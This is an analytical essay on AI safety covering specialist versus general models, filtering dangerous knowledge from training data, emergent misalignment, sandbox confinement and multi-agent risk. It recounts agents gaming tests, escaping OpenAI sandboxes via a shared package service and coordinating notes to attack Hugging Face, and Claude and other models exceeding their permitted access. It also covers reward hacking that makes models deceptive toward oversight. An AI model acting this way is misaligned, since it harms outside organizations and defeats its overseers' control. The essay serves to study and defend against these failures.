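Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that one general model can do work he had expected to require many specialized systems. In hindsight, the main criticism of his services model is that it overlooked how much cheaper it is to use one general model.

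Adapting one general model can be much cheaper than training many specialists. Suppose a specialist trained from scratch costs $100 million, while a general model costs $1 billion and each adaptation costs another $1 million. The two approaches cost about the same for ten jobs. For 1,000 jobs, the specialists cost $100 billion and the general model with its adaptations costs $2 billion. Once somebody has paid for the general model, it is also worth automating small jobs that would never have justified a $100 million specialist.

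This matters for safety because only the product is then narrow, as with Microsoft's diagnostic system, while the model underneath is still general. A flaw in that model can also carry over to everything developers build on it. But only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, so a regulator has fewer companies to inspect.

Current models are broad. Anthropic reports that in testing before release, Claude Fable 5.2 and its twin Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Nobody would have trained a separate system for each of these tasks. But Anthropic, which sells the models, chose these examples, and they don't show whether a specialized system would have done any of the tasks better or more cheaply.

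Specialist systems should keep their advantage where data are plentiful, the right answer is easy to score, and the same kind of question comes up millions of times. Protein structure prediction meets all three conditions. Specialist systems are also cheaper to run. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes), so a firm with millions of routine pages to translate has a good reason to use something smaller. But the cheapest way to get a small model is often to compress a general one. Narrow products will therefore probably stay common, but the kind of narrow training that made AlphaFold safe may be fairly rare.

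### Why tools tend to become agents

Karnofsky hoped that a powerful AI could remain an adviser. The essayist Gwern Branwen disputes this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will be more profitable and more intelligent than tools.

The argument about profit starts with the fact that people slow programs down. If a person takes up half the time spent on each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. To go faster, the firm has to remove the person. People may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by the humans' own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A human who can no longer judge the machine's choices slows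 it down without making it much safer.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is more original. The best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. An agent can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a system is looking for the temperature at which an alloy fails, among 1,000 possible settings. It needs about ten tests if it picks each one based on the last result, because each test halves the range, but nearly 1,000 if somebody has to fix all the tests in advance. Similarly, a medical trial that analyzes results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern extends this to choices inside a neural network, such as which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to compute.

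But this uses "action" very broadly. Choosing which corner of a photograph to concentrate on doesn't let a network move money. A metallurgist could also let the system propose each test and approve it herself, which would keep most of the benefit. Gwern makes a good case that systems learn better when they have choices, but most of those choices don't require letting them act freely in the world. Some critics add that the intelligence of current systems comes mainly from predicting a fixed body of text, and that agency is a fairly small addition. If they are right, a very capable tool is possible, but it would also be easy to turn into an agent.

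The tool might even recommend this. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that its owner's resources allow. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. A hospital that asked how to cut its waiting times might be told, without any deception, that the system should take over the appointments. The hospital could refuse, but it would have to keep refusing, even though the advice may be good.

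Products have already moved a long way from answering questions towards doing whole jobs. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 spent 30 hours on Fermat's Last Theorem, and Stripe gave Fable 5 a whole codebase to change. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of their online supplement, that training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, and they mention that OpenAI's o1 left its test environment to repair broken tests. The link is uncertain because companies train their models for long independent work as well as for good answers, so it is hard to tell which training makes them driven.

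### Leaving knowledge out

If most AI systems are going to be general and increasingly independent, a developer might at least keep the most dangerous knowledge out of them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

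Their filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms on a list, and a small AI model then judged whether the documents with at least two of those terms really had content of the dangerous kind. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

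They then tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they removed questions whose answers a model could guess without reading the question. In a harder format, where the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their other abilities did not appear to decline.

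The more important test was whether somebody could put the knowledge back by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on new data. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of the best older safeguards, but it made no difference to the filtered models.

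Filtering has a serious gap, however, because the filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing it. An agent that can search the web may therefore recover what the filter removed with a single search. The researchers reply that a person could do the same search, so the model would add little. That is fair when one page contains the answer, but less so when the answer is scattered across many papers that a novice couldn't follow. Adding an older safeguard to the filter helped, but no combination withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried.

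A filter also needs accurate labels, which are hard to get for hundreds of millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its targets but discarded more than 8% of the training data. Only 44% of the discarded text was a target. The rest was harmless, and much of it was probably useful biology.

One solution is to filter individual tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents. A biography may contain a single paragraph about its subject's illness, and a document filter has to keep all of the biography or none of it. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested token filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text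 as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger. But Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models big enough to have really dangerous abilities.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made their model worse at medicine while it learned everything else. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that trained the model to predict medical documents less accurately. They then measured how much medical text the model needed in fine-tuning to match an unfiltered one. The results below are for models with about a billion parameters.

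| Method | Tokens of medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then "unlearning" after training | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2,090,000 |

Suppression took about 20 times as many tokens to undo as filtering documents did, up from three times in their smallest model. That is still not much text, since two million tokens is roughly 15 long books, or 0.01% of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues found much greater resistance, but the results don't conflict, because O'Brien and colleagues tested for specialized facts. The test here was predicting medical articles, and a model can probably get better at that partly by picking up their writing style.

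The poor result for unlearning is typical. Rathi and Radford conclude from earlier work that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Developers therefore have to decide what to withhold before an expensive training run, when they know least about what the model will be able to do.

### Keeping the ability and guarding access to it

Anthropic restricts its strongest models differently. Like the earlier versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model, and only authorized organizations can use it without the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests too.

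This arrangement leaves the model's abilities intact. Someone who stole the parameters could run the model without the systems that screen Fable's requests. Those systems also do little to limit the model's own conduct inside the company. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would be safer in both situations, but only until it looked the material up.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep the ability, since the people who defend computer systems need it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for companies that run their models on their own machines. The model would lack sensitive knowledge, and the company would give trusted users access to a separate database that contains it. This might work well for facts about biological viruses. It looks much less promising for cyberattack, because skill at finding flaws in programs comes from skill at programming, and no company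 is going to filter out programming.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Adapting a general model to one job can change the rest of its behavior, which developers usually assume will stay roughly the same. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, so the difference seemed to come from the apparent intention behind the code.

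This is called *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The paper also demonstrates the effect in models with only half a billion parameters.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports similar results from training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding a model for wrong answers had the same effect as training it on examples of them.

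Some of their other findings are more reassuring. Training on 200 good examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Training on text written by people, instead of by another AI, caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. They also tested *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Models that learned to do this on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. That may be the most worrying of these results, because reward hacking can happen in ordinary training.

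Wang and colleagues think the model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that bad examples strengthen the bad characters. They identified a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the altered models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four other models and traced them to web pages with stories about villains and domination. Nadaf blocked a pattern of this kind throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was being taught, so this is not yet a way to adapt a model safely.

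Some of the evidence conflicts. In the one model Nadaf studied, the security-course version of the code produced at least as many misaligned answers as the original. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) and at first found that about 40 good examples cured it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid cure mostly disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar. Developers should therefore be cautious about relying on a quick repair.

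The effect looks real. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of bad data and tested them with 3,202 questions and tasks. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no misalignment. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly, for example in how often they deceived people or gave dangerous advice, so a single score may hide the behavior that matters most for a given product.

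The effects of removing a restriction can spread too. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two models to stop refusing requests in one area, such as safety, and the models then refused less in unrelated areas such as bias. A company that retrains a model to lift safeguards in one field for trusted customers might therefore weaken its safeguards in other fields. On the other hand, Qureshi reports that Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original discovery, sees a possible "emergent alignment", in which narrow good training leads to broader good behavior.

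None of this affects AlphaFold, which has no human characters to draw on. It does affect the more common kind of narrow AI, in which a company trains a general model for one purpose. That training doesn't remove the other things the model has learned, and it may change how the model behaves in ways the company never thought to test.

### Dangerous without being general

Even a system that stayed narrow could do great harm. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on AGI, but argues that many other serious risks don't. A person supplies the goal and the general competence, and the system supplies the one ability the person lacks. The article's comparison is to a toddler with a gun, who can still be deadly.

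How much a narrow system adds depends on who is using it. Suppose a harmful project has five stages and fails if any of them fails. A novice with a 20% chance at each stage succeeds 0.03% of the time, and a system that makes one stage certain raises this only to 0.16%. An expert might have a 90% chance at four of the stages but only a 1% chance at the fifth, and so succeed about 0.7% of the time. If the system makes the fifth stage certain, the expert's chance rises to about 66%. A test on novices could therefore make a narrow system look almost harmless even though it would be very dangerous if a few experts used it.

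In biology, the same knowledge can often be used to help or harm people. A model that predicts which compounds are poisonous helps a drug company avoid them, but it could also help an attacker look for them. The attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which a narrow model can't provide.

Cyberattacks face fewer of these physical obstacles. They can take place entirely on computers, and an attacker can run many copies of a program at once. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, but only if they reach the flaws before attackers do. A narrow system also isn't necessarily passive, since a program that did nothing except break into computers and copy itself would be extremely narrow.

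A company that worries about misuse therefore has to consider which narrow ability it is selling, as Aguirre does when he singles out virology.

### Results that would settle the matter

Experiments could help settle several of these disputes. To compare specialist systems with general models, two teams could work on the same job, such as reading hospital scans, with the same budget. One would train a specialist system from scratch, and the other would adapt a general model. The comparison would include running costs and serious mistakes. If specialist systems did better across a wide range of valuable jobs, developers would give up much less by staying narrow.

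The best test of filtering would compare two models as large as the leading commercial ones, identical except that one was trained without material on a harmless but difficult field. Researchers would give both models search tools and several days to work on problems in that field. If the filtered model still lagged far behind, withholding knowledge would be a serious safeguard even for agents. If it caught up by reading, filtering would be useful mainly for models without such tools.

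Domingues and colleagues note that the rival explanations of emergent misalignment make different predictions, but that researchers have tested each one on different models and data. Testing them all on the same models would help researchers compare them. Companies need to know before they adapt a model whether its behavior elsewhere will change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. If that holds for large commercial models, a company could check for likely problems before fine-tuning.

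It is harder to test whether a very capable tool can do without agency, because somebody has to build one first. If a full-scale version of Bengio's Scientist AI matched the leading agents at scientific questions and showed no sign of having its own aims, it would answer much of Gwern's argument that agents are more intelligent than tools, but not his argument that they are more profitable.

The danger of a particular narrow system is easier to measure. Researchers could give novices and experts harmless stand-in tasks, with and without the system's help. A large gain for experts alone would be a reason to control who has access, while a large gain for novices would be a reason not to release the system at all.

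## Can a useful system be kept confined?

If most powerful AI systems are going to be general, developers who want to restrict them will have to rely heavily on confinement. In 2026 several AI systems attacked outside organizations during tests. Some of them had not been confined at all, but these incidents are still better grounds for expecting confinement to fail than the evidence critics had long favored, which was a theorem about what computers can't do and a role-playing game in which a person playing an AI talked his way out of an imaginary box.

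### A theorem about predicting harm

Alfonseca and colleagues assume a best case for the developer, in which the box is perfect and experts can test the system inside it before deciding whether to let it out. They prove that no procedure can guarantee that the experts decide correctly.

The proof relies on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. This is sometimes easy. For example, a program that runs until it finds an odd number divisible by four will never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can give the right answer for every program. Suppose one could, and call it H. Somebody could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. It would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever, so H would be wrong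 in both cases.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can tell, for every program and every input, whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T where it can't affect anything, and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to do the harm. If T runs forever, the new program never gets that far.
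4. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program, that it receives the state of the world as input, and that it can take at least one harmful action. They add that a related result, Rice's theorem, rules out a perfect test for whether a machine is superintelligent. Developers might therefore not know for certain when they need the strongest box.

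### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for *every* program, but a developer only needs to deal with one. Alfonseca and colleagues' example of a hard problem illustrates the difference. A "busy beaver" is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2021 about 40 tiny programs with five internal states were still unresolved. An online collaboration still managed to settle the five-state case in 2024, with a proof that a computer checked.

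A developer can also refuse whatever it can't verify. Suppose a checker answers "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and the developer treats "don't know" as a no. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker of this kind that never approves a harmful program, but it implies that such a checker will sometimes reject a harmless one. For example, no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, but running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit. A developer who accepts only programs that stop in time will reject some good ones that are slow.

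The proof defines containment unusually strictly. The control strategy has to block the system whenever it would do harm and allow it to act whenever it wouldn't. A computer sealed in concrete meets only the first requirement. The theorem makes the familiar conflict between safety and usefulness precise by showing that no filter can be perfect at both. It doesn't establish how much usefulness a safe filter has to give up, which could be nearly all of it or hardly any.

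Turing's proof also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed amount, so a program running without outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Somebody could in principle check which, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Large programs are therefore hard to predict more because of their size than because of Turing's proof.

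Engineers can already prove that some programs, such as those used in train scheduling, behave correctly, by writing them in a restricted way. Alfonseca and colleagues think this can't help with superintelligence, because a system meant to tackle epidemics or poverty has to be too general and take in too much information about the world. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will prove the system itself harmless. But a developer who relies on confinement needs a proof about the box, which can be a much smaller and simpler program than the AI inside it.

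The theorem is more troubling when the AI's answer is a program, because there is no general method for finding out what that program will do if people run it outside the box. People can use approximate methods, but Alfonseca and colleagues warn that these will always leave some chance of error. The researchers acknowledge that people run billions of unproven programs every day without disaster, but doubt that this experience carries over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, since few of those programs were written by something far more intelligent than the people checking them.

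### The gatekeeper experiments

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether a human gatekeeper could keep an AI in a box if the AI could only talk. Since no computer of the time could hold a real conversation, a human played the AI in an online chat. According to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, the gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and it had only two hours to persuade them and could offer them nothing of value. At least two gatekeepers let it out.

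The games show that a warning is not enough to make a person immune to persuasion, but they provide very little evidence about how often persuasion works. If the AI player had only a 16% chance of winning each game, he would win two out of two about one time in 40, and at least two out of ten about half the time. The players also kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would have worked on a trained employee or depended on the particular volunteer.

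The gatekeepers weren't risking anything real, which may have made them more willing to give in. In the game, one person both talked to the AI and had the power to release it, an arrangement a well-run laboratory would avoid. But a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, so even a long run of failures by people playing the AI would not have been very reassuring.

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in 2026 didn't need to persuade a gatekeeper. They found flaws in software.

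### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It removed the safeguards that customers' versions have and ran the models in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, also took part. The main dates come from OpenAI's August technical report.

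| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | An agent in a training run leaves a note on an internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents find such notes and add their own. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team notices the notes and the forbidden internet access. |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator control of the service. A security alert leads staff to the cybersecurity test, but they advise that it need not stop. |
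| July 4–6 | The agents' heavy traffic knocks out the service. Staff discover the intrusion, take the service offline and rebuild it. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They run programs on 41 of its production servers and download four private collections of code. |
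| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack, without knowing who was responsible. |
| July 19 | An alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents gain administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems that day. |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack, stops the test, informs Hugging Face and tells the public. |

OpenAI detected the problem eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began and 54 days after agents first reached the internet. Before then, on July 17, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the company's monitoring as inadequate. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

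The agents got out through a shared service that they had permission to use. Programmers constantly need ready-made software packages. To make the sandboxes safer, OpenAI supplied these through an internal service so that the agents wouldn't have to contact public websites. But the service could reach the internet even though the agents couldn't, and agents in different sandboxes all used the same one.

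Confinement failed in two separate ways. The agents could leave notes for one another from the beginning, without breaking anything, because OpenAI had given them access to file storage. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were in contact during the week of the attack. The sandboxes separated the agents from the internet much better than from one another, and the agents had to exploit flaws in the service to get online.

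Lampson's rule was to confine any helper program that the customer couldn't trust. OpenAI mistakenly trusted the package service. Its sandboxes all depended on that service, so they could be no more secure than it was.

The agents also had a strong reason to look outside. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that investigated at OpenAI's request, told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. On either account, the agents were trying to do well on a test, and nobody has found evidence that they sought freedom for its own sake. A system may therefore attack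 its confinement without having any larger goal, if it works hard enough on a task it can't complete.

### Broken isolation and open access

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

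In all four cases, Claude had been connected to the internet by mistake, so it didn't have to defeat any isolation to reach real systems. The same outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The cases are therefore weaker evidence of bad aims than they may seem, because a model that believes such instructions will treat real companies as part of the exercise. But a developer that wrongly believes its system is confined is in a dangerous position, and Anthropic took months to discover the first case.

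The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access during testing. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions to learn what they can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. Between July 25 and 28, agents working on two security challenges went beyond their task and targeted real people and organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm, according to a passage from its technical paper that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes.

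The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what not to do online. AISI ended the tests when it discovered the activity. The rate of about 8% is worrying as a measure of how often these models overstep when nothing stops them, but it does not measure how well a sandbox works.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, obtaining data that required a fee or a token, and getting around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, though it considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and called their impact minimal.

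| Case | Access to the internet | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Blocked, except through a shared service | Agents broke through the isolation |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July and September | Supposedly blocked, but open by mistake | A misconfiguration left the test connected |
| AISI, July | Open on purpose | Agents targeted real people and organizations |
| Anthropic, disclosed in October | Available, with some restrictions | Claude worked around restrictions or did things it shouldn't have |

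In the formula for expected harm, the AISI test is mostly evidence about *p*, how often a system attempts harm. The OpenAI incident is also evidence about *q*, how often an attempt succeeds. Newspaper reports that call all of these cases "escapes" make sandboxes seem less secure than the evidence suggests, and make the models' conduct seem secondary.

The October cases involve a different kind of limit. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it may do once it gets there. In its example, an agent could use a gym's booking system, and nothing restricted whose reservations it could change. A sandbox can keep an agent out of the booking system, but an agent whose job is to make bookings needs access, so somebody has to set much finer limits on what it can do there.

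### Green's assessment of sandboxing

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tries to judge the dispute as an outsider to AI safety in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He harshly criticizes how OpenAI's staff handled the warning signs. One team saw the notes in May and did nothing. The company acted only when the agents' traffic crashed the service, and it then rebuilt the service without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

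This part of Green's account is almost encouraging, because a more careful company could have avoided those mistakes. But he points out that Anthropic and Google have had incidents too, that outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents on public websites, and that agents were still getting out in September. He thinks the known cases may be "just the tip of the iceberg".

Green's most original concern is that isolating agents one at a time may not confine them. In a passage that Willison (2026) also quotes, he observes that notes left by OpenAI's agents changed what other agents did, although each was in its own sandbox. He compares this to a *worm*, a program that spreads itself between computers. A worm made of text would need instructions that take over the agent reading them, and an agent that passes them on. OpenAI has shown in experiments that models can spread such instructions,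 though Green knows of no case outside the laboratory. Personal assistants that read email and shared documents would give a worm far more ways to spread than a package service did.

Whether a worm spreads depends on how many agents each infected agent takes over. Suppose an infected agent sends the worm's instructions to 20 others, and 10% of them obey. Each infected agent then infects two more on average, and the tenth round of infections reaches about 1,000 agents. If only 4% obey, each infects 0.8 on average, and the outbreak dies out. Imperfect defenses can therefore stop a worm, but a sandbox around each agent helps little if the agents' ordinary work is reading one another's messages.

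### Were these repairable faults?

Many security specialists would say that OpenAI used a poor sandbox. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited safety systems for nuclear plants, as saying that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She also said that an environment connected to a package service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often put critical systems behind an air gap. On this view, the incident reflects the habits of technology companies as much as the power of AI.

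The repairs are fairly conventional. OpenAI now requires risky code to run inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer within a real one, with two independent layers of network controls around it. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. A forum commenter who writes as deepy argues that getting through two strong layers is much harder than finding a flaw in a package service. Preventing agents from leaving notes should be easy, because a service that supplies packages doesn't need to let them write anything.

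Alderson, a commentator on software, attributes the failures partly to staff, who misjudged alerts or had grown used to false alarms. He adds that "detection is not containment", since an alarm stops nothing unless somebody acts on it. A company can fix this too, but keeping staff alert for years is harder than fixing a piece of software once.

The main difficulty for the optimistic view is that the agents used flaws nobody had known about. Staff can be blamed for not installing an available patch, but not for failing to fix an undiscovered flaw. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that the company always tried to patch the flaws but found it impossible to patch everything a creative AI could do.

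A test by the security firm Trail of Bits supports the employee. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped often enough to convince the tester. The tester blamed the number of features an agent could attack, including seemingly harmless ones such as a display, which suggests that a stripped-down machine would do better. OpenAI says it has moved its research agents to a smaller type of virtual machine, but that alone doesn't show that the new type will contain them.

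Security repairs also have to keep pace with the models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* predicts that making computer security strong enough for reliable containment will take years, while AI abilities advance much faster. AI can also help defenders find flaws, so the gap won't necessarily keep growing, but a sandbox that contains current models may still fail to contain those released a year later.

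OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. These explanations are compatible, because misalignment led the agents to try to get out and weak security let them succeed. Fixing either might have prevented the attack, but a company that fixes only the security will still have models that look for the next flaw. This is why deepy worries that better sandboxes could increase the danger in the long run, if OpenAI treats them as sufficient grounds for resuming paused work.

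The faults look repairable for testing, which is the easier case for confinement, but much less so for products. An agent taking a test can work from a fixed copy of the packages it needs, on machines with no route to the internet, and nobody loses much if it works more slowly. A product needs access to things its customers care about. Better engineering can strengthen the confinement, but it can't keep those things out of the agent's reach when customers are paying for it to have access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have flatly refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and the company's programmers were more productive as a result.

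### Tests that would distinguish the two readings

If the failures of 2026 were ordinary engineering faults, good sandboxes should hold even when strong agents try hard to get out. If confinement of useful systems is failing for a more fundamental reason, agents will keep finding new routes however carefully engineers close the old ones. The events of early July look like a small test, since agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. But the repair was hasty and left the shared service in place, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

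Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is that nobody can tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Developers could start by stating exactly what each sandbox is supposed to prevent. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* calls a sandbox "a falsifiable claim", meaning that its makers should define it precisely enough for someone to prove them wrong. OpenAI's description of its test environment as "highly isolated" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "Agents in this environment can't send data to any outside computer".

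Outside testers could then instruct the strongest available agents to disprove the claim, using an isolated copy of the system. If 300 serious attempts all failed, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 1%, because a 1% success rate would produce 300 straight failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million failed attempts. Runs in which the agents never tried to get out shouldn't count.

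The testers could also estimate how many flaws remain by planting some themselves. Suppose they hide 50 flaws in the copy, and the agents find 45 of them and 18 real ones. If real flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones, the agents have found about 90% of the real flaws, so there were about 20 and about two remain. That assumption is the estimate's main weakness, because the most dangerous flaws may be of a kind that the testers wouldn't think to plant.

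Repeating these tests with each new generation of models would be more informative than any single result. Suppose engineers repair every flaw that one generation finds. If the next generation, with the same time and computing power, finds almost none, the repairs are removing flaws faster than models are getting better at finding them. If it finds as many as the last one did, confinement works only until a better model arrives, and developers would have to test each new model in a box that had held only older ones.

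Finally, researchers could measure how much less useful agents are when confined. They would give the same agents a month of ordinary work, such as maintaining software for a real company, both in a sandbox that had survived the attacks and in the looser environment the company normally uses. If the agents did nearly as well in the sandbox, developers would have little excuse for using anything weaker. If the agents could do the work only after someone reopened a series of connections, the testers should attack the sandbox again with those connections open, because customers would be using that version.

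## Do many weaker agents add up to a strong one?

A developer who doubts that a sandbox will contain one strong agent might use many weaker ones instead, since no single agent could do much damage. That is reassuring only if the agents can't do together what none of them could do alone. The July incident and several experiments from the autumn of 2026 provide some evidence on this, although nearly all the agents involved were far from weak.

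### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Developers usually test for dangerous abilities one model at a time. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that such tests could miss the arrival of AGI, because general ability may first appear in a network of sub-AGI agents with complementary skills. They call this the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*.

In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent receives the request and divides up the work. A second agent searches for company filings and market news, a third extracts figures such as revenue, and a fourth writes and runs programs to analyze the trends. The first agent then combines the results into an analysis of the company's finances that none of the agents could produce alone.

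A group of agents could be far more capable than any one of its members. Suppose a financial report has four parts, and each agent succeeds at its own part 95% of the time but at any other part only 20% of the time. An agent working alone produces a good report 0.8% of the time (0.95 × 0.2³), while four agents each doing their own part succeed 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Someone who tested the agents one by one would conclude that they couldn't produce good financial reports.

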